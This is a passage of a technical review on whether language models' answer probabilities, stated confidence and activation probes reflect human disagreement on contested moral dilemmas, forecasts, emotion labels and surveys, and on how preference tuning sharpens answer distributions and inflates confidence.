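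Another approach treats disagreement between two probes as a sign of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues trained separate probes on the five parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of labelled scenarios: deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. In six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, they fitted a logistic regression to the last token's activation at every layer. The probes did well on the kind of scenarios they were trained on, reaching 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism in Llama-3.3-70B.

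The researchers then tested each probe on the other four parts. In the same model, the deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue scenarios, and the commonsense probe was right on 51% of the justice scenarios, which is about chance. The probes remained confident even when they transferred badly, with calibration errors above 0.4. A probe that is right 51% of the time with an error of 0.4 is about 91% confident on average. Its large margins show only that the new scenarios lie far along the direction it learned. Temperature scaling can't make such a probe useful, since at chance accuracy it can at best push every probability toward 0.5.

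The conflict score combines the deontology probe's probability p(d) with the utilitarian probe's probability p(u):

conflict = |p(d) − p(u)| × min(c(d), c(u)), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

If the two probes gave Ana's lie 0.10 and 0.80, their scores would differ by 0.70 and the less confident probe would have a c of 0.6. The conflict would be 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the deontology probe gave 0.45 instead, the conflict would fall to 0.035. Conflict is high only when both probe scores are far from 0.5 and on opposite sides of it.

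Xu and colleagues took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of this score, had the model answer each one ten times at a temperature of 1.2, and measured the entropy of its choices. Conflict and entropy correlated at 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to inflate the correlation. The estimates are also imprecise. Mistral's and Llama's rest on 62 scenarios each, and the 95% interval for Llama runs from 0.07 to 0.53.

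The outcome here is how much a model's own answers vary, and no human respondents took part. In the kidney study, people went against the majority far more often than models did, so a signal that predicts when a model's answers vary may be a poor predictor of when people disagree.

After submitting the paper, the researchers ran further checks and reported that the results weakened its conclusions. When they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly, so the probes relied partly on the benchmark's phrasing. Steering the model, by adding a probe's direction to its activations while it ran, changed whether it preferred option A or option B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The researchers also had not controlled for difficulty, and a long or confusing scenario could make the probes disagree and the model's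 answers vary without any moral conflict.

The training labels may explain part of this. For utilitarianism, the model saw a pleasant and an unpleasant scenario in random order, and the label was whether the pleasant one was option A. The deontology prompts contained an excuse and a question about whether the scenario should occur. A high utilitarian probe score on a scenario like Ana's therefore may not mean approval, and a gap between the two scores may not mean that duty and consequences conflict.

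The conflict score was fairly stable. Scores from probes refitted on resampled training data correlated at about 0.76. But the set of scenarios scoring in the lowest quarter changed a good deal between refits, so a fixed cutoff for "no conflict" would be unreliable.

### Mixtures of ethical frameworks

A probe can also learn from graded labels. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps. GPT-OSS-120B then divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step, for example 40 for deontology, 30 for utilitarianism, 20 for virtue ethics and 10 for contractualism. Linear probes with a softmax output learned to predict the whole mixture from the activation at the end of the step. Training minimized the KL divergence between the predicted and labelled mixtures.

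The best probes had a divergence of 0.123 for Llama and 0.137 for Qwen, compared with 0.159 and 0.165 for baselines that used only the reasoning step. This is a real but modest improvement. For example, if the label is 35/25/20/15/5, giving every theory 20 points results in a divergence of about 0.14.

The labels come from a model. Three annotators checked a sample, and their mixtures had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the model's. A mixture that weights all five theories equally has a similarity of 0.89 with a 35/25/20/15/5 mixture, so the check is only weak evidence that the model's labels get the differences between theories right.

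Even accurate mixtures would not measure moral doubt. A model might divide a step equally between duties and consequences and conclude that a fraud is wrong on both grounds. It might also consider only consequences and be unable to decide whether Ana's lie did more good than harm. The study is more useful as a demonstration of method, because its training penalty works for any set of shares. The same kind of probe would predict how people split if two or more answers replaced the five theories and respondents' votes replaced the points.

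### Morality, evaluation or the word "morally"

A probe that separates right from wrong may be detecting something broader than morality. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested 14 open models on 227 pairs of short phrases. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed by a non-moral standard such as etiquette, as in greeting or avoiding the host of a party. A third group involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. The models completed each phrase with and without "morally" at the end, and the researchers compared the probability of words like "good" and "acceptable" with that of words like "bad" and "wrong".

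They first looked at attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. They had already picked out ten heads in each model that affected moral answers, and these heads mattered about as much for prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other judgments of conduct when the prompt contained "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't.

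The researchers computed a direction by averaging the difference in activation between the better and worse versions of the non-moral pairs. Adding it to the activations for other phrases made the verdicts more favourable in all 14 models, for both moral and non-moral phrases. Directions computed separately from moral and non-moral pairs were also similar, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.94. A probe trained on acceptable and unacceptable acts may well learn this general good–bad direction. Its margin for Ana's lie could then be small because the story mixes pleasant and unpleasant elements, whether or not people disagree about the lie.

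Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of learned features, and found that most of the features that seemed to respond to moral prompts were following the word "morally". These features were 70% to 99% as active on phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on moral phrases, and nearly inactive when the word was missing. If contested and clear cases come in different prompt templates, a probe could learn to distinguish the templates and appear to detect disagreement.

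The models held information about which standard applied. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time. The researchers then removed or exchanged the direction carrying this information in the eight smaller models. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of a moral pair weakened by 2% to 11%, more than it did for other pairs. A researcher could fit one probe to the verdict and another to whether the question is moral, and use the second to exclude cases like the loaf of bread, where the verdict score is small because there is nothing to judge.

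The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of five annotators agreed on which version was better, so these results don't show how the models handle contested cases.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied dilemmas that set two moral concerns against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain. Probes distinguished sentences describing these dilemmas from matched neutral sentences with an average accuracy of 94%. Only about 12% of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane formed by the directions for its two concerns. The paper concludes that the models represent moral tension separately from a resolved judgment.

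That conclusion goes further than the evidence. There were only 16 training pairs per type of dilemma, and the activations have 2,048 entries, so some of the remaining 88% is probably estimation error. The probes were also trained against neutral sentences, so they learned to detect a dilemma rather than measure how evenly it divides people. Ana's lie and a lie that nobody would forgive could both get high scores. A better contrast would be between dilemmas that split people evenly and dilemmas that raise the same two concerns but on which nearly everyone agrees.

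### What a fair comparison would need

A probe trained on the share of respondents who chose each answer has an advantage over a model's unadjusted answer probability, because the probe has been fitted to how people split on similar cases. With activations of 4,096 entries, it also has 4,097 adjustable parameters. If its scores come closer to the human split, the reason may be the training labels rather than the activations.

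The output signals therefore need recalibrating on the same labelled cases. For the answer probability, this means fitting a slope a and a shift c in the estimate σ(a·d + c), where d is the difference between the two answers' logits. Stated confidence can go through the same function if it is made positive when the model calls the act acceptable and negative when it doesn't. The stated split also needs recalibrating, and it may be the hardest signal to outperform, given how well GPT-5's stated proportions did.

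A majority-trained probe should get this two-number correction too. If it then tracks the split as closely as a share-trained probe does, the margins of ordinary moral probes already contained the ordering. If only the share-trained probe tracks the split well, the activations contain information about disagreement that ordinary moral probes miss.

The number of training cases can determine whether a probe outperforms the answer probability. With unlimited data, a probe on the last layer should do at least as well, because it could in principle reproduce the answer probability. With 200 cases it could easily do worse, because it has thousands of weights to estimate, while recalibrating the answer probability requires estimating only two. A fair study would repeat the comparison with different numbers of cases.

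Even if the probe predicts disagreement clearly better than the model's outputs do, it may have learned only which words and topics go with controversy. Testing this requires a classifier that sees only the text and trains on the same cases and shares. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) examines whether the spread of people's ratings can be inferred from features of the item. If a simple text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may still be a practical way to find divisive cases, but its performance isn't evidence that the language model represents disagreement beyond these word and topic associations.

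The test cases must also differ from the training cases in more than wording. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* applied this strictly by keeping all the texts about one event together and testing every probe on events that were not in its training data. The study also checked that an irrelevant sentence didn't change a probe's score, and that one probe didn't score a sentence denying a motive as evidence of that motive. Moral probes need similar checks, given the trouble with paraphrase and negation. The researcher should also choose the layer without looking at the test cases. In the study of framework mixtures, 26 of Llama's 81 layers were nearly as good as the best one, so the choice of the highest-scoring layer on the test set would depend mostly on chance.

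Some suitable human data exist. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes a survey on 300 scenarios in which someone breaks a moral rule, with "blame", "support" and "neutral" as the possible answers. The 135 Reddit dilemmas in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* could show whether a margin tracks how people split or how certain they are. Both sets are small. With 100 test cases and a correlation of 0.50 with the human shares, the 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63. The 1,618 dilemmas that Russo and colleagues used would allow a more precise comparison, but the shares would be noisier because each dilemma has only about 32 judgments.

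## Direct comparisons of the signals on other tasks

No known study compares answer probabilities, stated confidence and probe scores with human disagreement on the same moral cases, but a few come close. Dasdan and colleagues collected certainty ratings and neuron activity on trolley problems, but from separate replies and without human respondents. *BayesBench* (2026) measures the probability of a verdict on conflicts from Reddit, but it studies how the model's belief changes as it learns more about each conflict. Dillion and colleagues compared self-reports with sampled answers on moral scenarios but did not fit a probe.

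Comparisons on other tasks are more common. Most use questions with right answers, so they measure correctness calibration. Fewer use tasks on which people disagree, which are closer to the case of Ana's lie.

### Forecasts and mathematics

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) compares probes with stated confidence on questions about future events. A model read news articles, reasoned, gave a short answer such as a name, and stated the probability that the answer was right. The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained for forecasting. The other two, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, were general models. The researchers trained probes on each model's activations to predict whether its answer would turn out to be right.

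| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe had less than half the calibration error of stated confidence, but the two signals had equal AUROC, meaning they were equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones. The model's stated confidence was too high. It was right 70% of the time when it stated 0.93, and only 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. An increasing function that maps 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would remove much of this error without changing the ranking. Fitting that function requires forecasts labeled right or wrong, and the probe had already trained on thousands of them.

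So this result is weak evidence that the activations held better information about which forecasts would fail than the model's own statement did. It also doesn't show that the two signals hold the same information, because their AUROCs could match even if one was better at ranking forecasts about sport and the other at ranking forecasts about elections. A simple test would be to combine the two scores, which should beat either score alone if they make different mistakes.

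The probe's good calibration also depended on how it summarised the activations across the text. The researchers tried three methods. Probes that took a weighted average, with learned weights, ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. The probe in the table instead measured which parts of the activation vectors tend to be large together, and it was much better calibrated.

The probe's advantage in ECE narrowed on questions from new sources. Its ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on sports questions, and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera.

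The GLM results are stronger because the probes also ranked forecasts better, which no rescaling of stated confidence can achieve. But the reasoning text sometimes already contained the answer or a probability, which a probe could pick up. With those cases removed, the probes' advantage in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

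One experiment in the study compared all three kinds of signal on mathematics. The researchers trained a probe on 3,999 problems, then tested it on 580 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 145 competition problems from a different collection. The probe's AUROC was 0.894, against 0.752 for the best output signal, the average probability of all the tokens in the response. The probe was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270 for the best alternative, a recalibrated token score.

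The researchers then repeated the test on a version of the model trained to give correct answers and accurate confidence statements. The probe still ranked attempts best, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865, but recalibrated stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.125 against 0.143. On mathematics, the activations therefore contained information about errors that the outputs lacked, and which signal was best calibrated depended on the model's training.

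The token score is a weaker signal here than it would be on a moral dilemma. It is averaged over a long solution, so it mostly measures how predictable the writing was, whereas the answer probability on a two-option dilemma measures the model's preference between the two verdicts.

In the study's last experiment, the researchers made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer immediately and compared the results with its answers after reasoning. Its stated confidence was almost the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised the probability of the leading answer on 67% of the questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and made the model settle on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. If moral reasoning works similarly, answer probabilities measured before reasoning will be split more evenly between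 "acceptable" and "unacceptable" than those measured after it.

### Confidence before and after an answer

Kale found that probes had an advantage in both calibration and ranking across a wider range of questions. The study covered nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions and compared probes with stated confidence in five open models. After the model had answered, switching from stated confidence to the best probe changed the scores as follows:

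| Domain | Change in ECE | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Logic | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | −0.06 | +0.07 |

The gains in AUROC matter more than the drops in ECE, because rescaling the scores alone can't raise AUROC. The gains suggest that the activations contained information about the model's errors that its written confidence did not. But Kale did not test answer probabilities, which might have contained the same information.

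The study mainly proposes a way to predict confidence before the model answers. A first probe uses the activations after the answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. A second predictor learns to reproduce that estimate using only the activations from before the answer. On factual questions, the AUROC was 0.696 for an ordinary probe on the earlier activations, 0.731 for the second predictor, and 0.756 for the probe on the later activations.

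The second predictor learned from graded numbers such as 0.6 or 0.9, while the ordinary probe learned from right-or-wrong labels. Graded targets carry more information per example, which is also the argument for training moral probes on the share of respondents who chose each answer. The method needs more labelled data than it appears to from the graph of results. With only 25 training examples, the second predictor beat an ordinary probe, but those 25 targets came from a first probe trained on the full set of labels, so they already contained what it had learned from many more questions.

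Predictors that Kale trained on one dataset worked reasonably well on others in the same domain but much worse in a different domain, such as when they were trained on factual recall and tested on mathematics. A researcher therefore has little reason to expect a probe for errors in trivia to provide useful information about Ana's lie.

### Stated confidence against token probability

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or answer probabilities are better calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than answer probabilities estimated by sampling, in models tuned with human feedback. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better than stated confidence for less common questions. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues also found token probabilities better calibrated, for Llama-3-8B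 on a dataset that emphasises obscure facts.

Kim and Kang show that such conflicts can arise from the measurement alone, because the same answer's token probability changes with the prompt. The table gives the average AUROC over 20 model-dataset combinations, with each answer and its stated confidence held fixed.

| Text before the answer | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.568 | 0.702 |
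| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| The original prompt, which also asks for a probability | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better after the bare question, but token probability looks clearly better after the prompt that had produced the answer. Changing the instruction reversed the ranking, while moving the word "Answer:" into the model's reply made little difference. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better signal changed between the first and last prompts by a margin too large to be explained by chance.

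The same number of reversals occurred under ECE, but for a different reason. Token probabilities were low after the bare question and high after the original prompt. Probabilities are well calibrated only if they match accuracy, so low ones require most answers to be wrong and high ones require most to be right. The original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model was right more than half the time, and in none where it was right less than half the time.

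Split calibration has the same weakness. If a prompt raises a model's probability of "acceptable" on every case, the model will seem to match people better on a set of dilemmas where most respondents approve and worse on a set where most disapprove, even though the increase doesn't help identify which cases are divisive.

Other choices affected the gap between the signals less than the change of prompt, which shifted it by 0.287. Replacing the standard ECE with one of three other estimators changed the gap by 0.005 to 0.027. Requiring an exact match when marking answers changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.

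When the options were lettered, as they usually are in moral studies, the same signal always had the better AUROC, and the gap between the signals changed by only 0.043 on average. Studies still need to report the full prompt, because Qwen3.5-9B continued to show large changes in ECE.

A further experiment casts doubt on what stated confidence measures. The researchers wrote an answer into the model's reply themselves and let the model add only the probability. Correct answers got just 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answers to the same questions. In 46% of the pairs both answers got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. Writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the difference between correct and wrong answers.

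A researcher could run the same check on Ana's lie by giving the model the answer "acceptable" in one prompt and "unacceptable" in another. If the model states 0.80 for the first and 0.75 for the second, the numbers can't both be probabilities of being right, because they add up to more than 1. It would also be a mistake to read the 0.80 as an estimate of an 80/20 split among people. The difference between the two ratings might still track how people split on the case, and measuring it would require only one extra prompt per case.

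### Emotions and subjective language

On tasks where people disagree, a model's uncertainty usually tracks their disagreement only weakly. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, using 28 categories. Three to five people had already labelled each comment. The researchers took 40 answers per comment from each model, ten at each of four temperatures, and compared the entropy of these answers with the entropy of the human labels.

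The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.24 for Qwen3-8B. RoBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled comments from the same collection, reached 0.47. Labels from three to five people give a noisy measure of disagreement, which limits how high any correlation can be. If RoBERTa's training data did not include the test comments, its result shows that this limit is at least 0.47, well above the general models' correlations.

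Recalibration brought some models closer to human choices, but not as close as RoBERTa. One method fitted a separate increasing function for each emotion to convert a model's rate of choosing that emotion into an estimate of the human rate. This cut the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.56 to 0.49 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.58 to 0.50 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is between a quarter and a third of the way to RoBERTa's 0.30. It made the match slightly worse for Qwen3-8B. Recalibrating with a single temperature helped much less than fitting separate functions.

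The models did best when a comment's wording made the emotion obvious. For gratitude, the correlation between human and model rates across comments was 0.59 to 0.76, depending on the model. For realization, which is seldom signaled by a specific word, it was 0.05 to 0.18. This is discouraging for moral dilemmas, because contested cases often have no single word that settles the verdict. Words like "stole" and "rescued" may make a case easy for people and models alike, but Ana's story requires a judgment about the father, the brother and what a dying man is owed.

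Stated confidence can be trained to follow human disagreement directly. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* does this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. The model gives a label, a rationale that mentions possible grounds for disagreement, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. After supervised training, reinforcement learning rewards the model for the quality of the rationale and for confidence that matches the annotators. With two labels, the second reward comes to

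reward = 1 − |q − p|

where p is the share of annotators who chose a given label and q is the probability that the model's answer and confidence imply for it.

If the method were applied to Ana's lie, "acceptable" with a confidence of 0.95 would earn 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. "Unacceptable" with a confidence of 0.60 implies a q of 0.40 for "acceptable" and would earn 0.80. The reward is therefore higher for a mild verdict on the minority side than for an overconfident one on the majority side. That is right if the number is meant to describe opinion, but such a number is a stated split rather than confidence in the usual sense.

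The paper reports that the training brought the models' confidence closer to human disagreement and reduced overconfidence on borderline texts without harming accuracy. But the reward is flawed for texts on which people are less evenly divided. Each text had only about three to six annotators. Suppose 90% of people would call a text offensive and five of them label it. All five will call it offensive 59% of the time, making the observed share 1. Always answering 1 earns an average reward of 0.90, while answering 0.90, the true value, earns 0.88. Using squared error, as in the Brier score, would remove the incentive to answer 1.

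Disagreement between models is another possible signal. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies, 100 per study, with identical instructions. The models disagreed with one another more on the texts that also divided the students. Measuring this disagreement requires no activations or token probabilities, so it works with any model a researcher can query.

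It may be less useful for moral questions. When the researchers clarified vague coding rules, agreement rose among the students and between students and models, which suggests that much of the original disagreement came from the rules. But people who agree on what "acceptable" means may still disagree about Ana. On the Reddit dilemmas that Russo and colleagues studied, drawing answers from a panel of models helped only slightly.

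### Survey answers and votes

Surveys of political and social opinion are the closest substitute for contested moral cases, because they provide a distribution of human answers to compare models against, and many of their questions have no correct answer. Three studies have compared this distribution with both model activations and outputs.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang fitted probes that predict how 22 demographic groups answer survey questions. The probes matched the human distributions 52% to 66% better than the models' next-token probabilities did, and nearly as well as fine-tuning, with nearly 300 times less computation. The information about group opinions appeared in the middle layers. They traced the gap between the probes and the next-token probabilities to the model's last step, which uses the stored token vectors as fixed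 weights. A different set of weights on the same activations gave a much better estimate of opinion.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's activations can contain information about human disagreement that its answer probabilities reflect poorly. But only the probes were trained on people's survey answers, so part of the 52% to 66% may come from that training.

Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, avoided this problem when forecasting vote shares in six national elections. They trained their probes to recognise statements of each party's positions, taken from websites that help voters choose a party, rather than to predict vote shares.

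Each layer of a model contains many fixed vectors and adds each one to the activations by an amount that depends on the text. The researchers selected the vectors most closely aligned with or opposed to a party's probe direction, and kept those that affected the probability of the party's name. They then gave the model descriptions of voters, with details such as age, education and views on immigration, and recorded how strongly each description activated the party's vectors. They added up these amounts over many descriptions to estimate each party's share.

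The estimates were often closer to representative surveys than next-token probabilities, but the results varied between countries, parties and models. For many countries, the internal method did better when the descriptions used demographic facts such as age and employment. When they used opinions, the results varied more between countries. The paper suggests using the entropy of the output probabilities to decide when to prefer the internal estimate. The probes used no vote shares, so any improvement is harder to attribute to an advantage in labels. Like the Moral Machine comparison, the method measures population totals, which can be accurate despite large errors on individual voters.

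### A probe that was closer but ranked no better

The most careful of the three studies, Robbani's *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), gives reasons for doubt. It compared Mistral-7B with Pew Research Center survey answers from 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. A linear probe predicted the distribution of each group's answers from the 128 numbers produced by a single attention head in the model's eleventh layer. Robbani tested the probe by leaving out one group at a time.

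The probe was 21% to 31% closer to the survey in Wasserstein distance than the model's own answer probabilities, depending on which pair of attributes defined the groups. Temperature scaling the answer probabilities hardly helped, reducing their distance only from 0.300 to 0.298 for groups defined by age and party. Temperature scaling can't remove a preference for a particular answer letter, so correcting for that preference might have helped more.

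Robbani then tried a baseline that ignores the group and predicts the average of the other groups' real answers to each question. Its distance was 0.133 for age and party, compared with 0.211 for the best reading of the activations. For education and income, the figures were 0.135 and 0.234. The probe did considerably worse even though leaving out one group at a time still let it train on the data behind the baseline, the other groups' answers to the same questions.

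The next test was whether the signals could rank the groups on a given question, for instance by showing that young Democrats favour a policy more than old Republicans do.

| Signal | Correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Probe on the whole layer | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Probe on the single head | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| Model's answer probabilities | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Ceiling set by survey sampling | 0.81 to 0.86 |

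All the signals were close to useless, and the model's own outputs were at least as good as the probes. Sampling noise can't explain the low scores, since a perfect signal would have scored above 0.8 even with that noise.

The probe's smaller distance therefore came from getting the general level of opinion on a question roughly right, which it could do without capturing how the groups differ.

Averaging results over many questions can hide the same failure. Robbani also measured how far apart the model's activations were for each pair of groups, and compared this distance with how differently the two groups answered up to 300 survey questions. In the best cases the correlation was 0.63, after correcting for selecting the best location. The activations therefore reflected fairly well which groups resemble each other overall, but too coarsely to be useful for any single question. A moral probe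 could fail the same way, by tracking topics rather than individual cases.

The map also had little influence on what the model wrote. Replacing the entire group description in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their total error. So even if a probe predicted the human split on Ana's lie, that wouldn't show the model had used the information to reach its verdict.

### From right answers to human shares

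The forecasting, trivia and mathematics probes all learned from outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true or a solution was right. Ana's lie has no such outcome, only the judgments of the 60 people who accepted it and the 40 who did not, so a researcher who wants to reuse the method has to decide what to count as an outcome.

If the majority verdict stands in for the correct answer, even a perfectly calibrated probe would estimate how often the model agrees with the majority, not how many people agree with the model.

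Marking each of the model's verdicts against one randomly drawn respondent avoids this. Tao and colleagues did much the same when they measured ECE. Training would then pull the probe's score for a verdict of "acceptable" on Ana's lie toward 0.60, and the rest of Sarfati and colleagues' procedure can stay the same.

Moral dilemmas can be evaluated more strictly than forecasts because errors can be measured on individual cases. A researcher who asks 100 people about Ana's lie can estimate the share of people who give each answer in that case. A forecast question has only one outcome, so nobody can check whether 0.70 was the right probability for it, and calibration has to be measured over groups of questions.

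Labelled clear moral cases are plentiful, but they contain few examples of the intermediate shares that a probe would have to predict on contested cases. Nearly everyone agrees on the clear cases, so their shares are all close to 0 or 1. The mathematics probe worked well on problems from a collection it had not seen, but its training problems included both of the outcomes it had to distinguish, successes and failures.

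Robbani's baseline has no exact counterpart for a new dilemma, since nobody has answered it yet. The simplest substitute is to predict the average split in the training cases. If the majorities in a set of contested cases are spread evenly between 55% and 75%, predicting 65% every time is off by 5 points on average, so a probe with an error of 6 points would do worse than that constant guess. A harder baseline to beat is the average split on the five most similar training cases. The researcher can also put those five cases, with their splits, in the prompt when asking the model for a stated split, as *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) did when it showed models a group's real answers to the five most similar survey questions. The comparison with a trained probe would then be fairer, because the model's stated split would also draw on human data.

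## What tuning does to answer probabilities and stated confidence

Most of the models discussed so far were already tuned as assistants. Tuning may be why their answer probabilities match human opinion poorly, or the base models may have matched it poorly too. To find out which, researchers compare a base model with its tuned version on the same questions. In these comparisons, tuning usually makes answer probabilities more extreme. The results for stated confidence are less consistent, and few of the comparisons include moral questions.

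### Why rewards favor a single answer

If annotators split 60/40 in favor of calling Ana's lie acceptable, a reward model that fits them perfectly scores "acceptable" 0.41 higher than "unacceptable". When the only goal is to maximize expected reward, the best policy is to answer "acceptable" every time, because moving any probability to that answer raises the expected reward. The 40 annotators who disagreed make the gap smaller but don't change which policy is best. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of collapse onto a single best sequence as a common problem, both in its own experiments and in earlier work.

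Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = E[R(y)] − β × KL(p‖p₀)

Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, p₀ and p are the model's probabilities before and after training, and β is the weight on the penalty. The probabilities that maximize this objective are

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes them sum to one. This is the general form of the earlier calculation for Ana's lie, in which the reward gap divided by β set how far training moved the odds.

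An exponential is never zero, so every answer the starting model might give keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which probability concentrates on one or a few answers. But the guarantee is weak, because a one-in-a-million chance of "unacceptable" would satisfy it. If two answers have equal rewards, the penalty also preserves the ratio between their probabilities, so a model that starts at 90/10 stays at 90/10, whether or not people are divided that way.

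The penalty does not preserve the ratio when rewards differ. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings, such as a low β, tend to define an optimum with a single peak. In those settings, mode collapse comes from successful training, not from a fault in the algorithm. The paper's project page gives 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a 60/40 split into 99.997/0.003.

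Even a large β doesn't make the tuned model's answer probabilities match human opinion. Mukobi and colleagues describe the optimum as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If β is 1 and the model starts at 50/50 on Ana's lie, the reward gap of 0.41 moves it to 60/40. But a base model that has already learned the 60/40 split from its training text ends at 69/31, because the split is counted in both the prior and the reward. The more closely the base model matches people before tuning, the more clearly this shift is a distortion.

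Other training objectives lead to different answer probabilities. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward drives the collapse and that the penalty only counteracts it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the model gives answers in proportion to their rewards. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the model would answer 60/40. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that all good answers become equally likely. This keeps answers diverse, but if both verdicts on Ana counted as good, the model would answer 50/50.

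### Rewards for sounding sure

Reward models can also favor a response because it expresses more confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse responses from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even if the response was the worse one in its pair. They also rated the worse response above the better one much more often when the worse one had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score.

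The language models changed in the same direction. On a commonsense quiz, two models with only supervised tuning spread their stated confidence over much of the scale. Their counterparts trained with reinforcement learning or DPO mostly stated confidence near the top.

The reward model's tendency to reward high confidence scores can't be the whole explanation. In the main experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning worsened the calibration of stated confidence even though the training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so there were none to reward. The reward model may have rewarded a confident tone that then carried over to the stated scores, but the experiments didn't test this.

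Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the reward model to reward high confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. On a set of school mathematics problems, this lowered the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The correction suits questions with one right answer and would help less with Ana's lie. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer "acceptable", the retrained reward model would still reward high confidence in that answer, because it was the better response in most pairs.

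### Early evidence

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included plots of the model's calibration before and after post-training. Mukobi and colleagues are among those who cite it as evidence that RLHF harms calibration. But comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't show which stage of post-training caused the change.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the training stages separately in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They tested it on predicting ordinary text, completing factual statements and answering multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning worsened calibration, especially when another model had written the training examples. Methods that update only a small share of the weights did less damage. RLHF left calibration roughly unchanged, but it came after instruction tuning, so this shows only that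 it did little further harm to a model whose calibration had already worsened.

### Sharper answers at each stage

More recent work finds damage from both supervised and preference tuning. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and told them to draw one answer from it. The researchers repeated each request 200 times and measured the total variation distance between the distribution of answers and the target distribution. GPT-4o answered A all 200 times.

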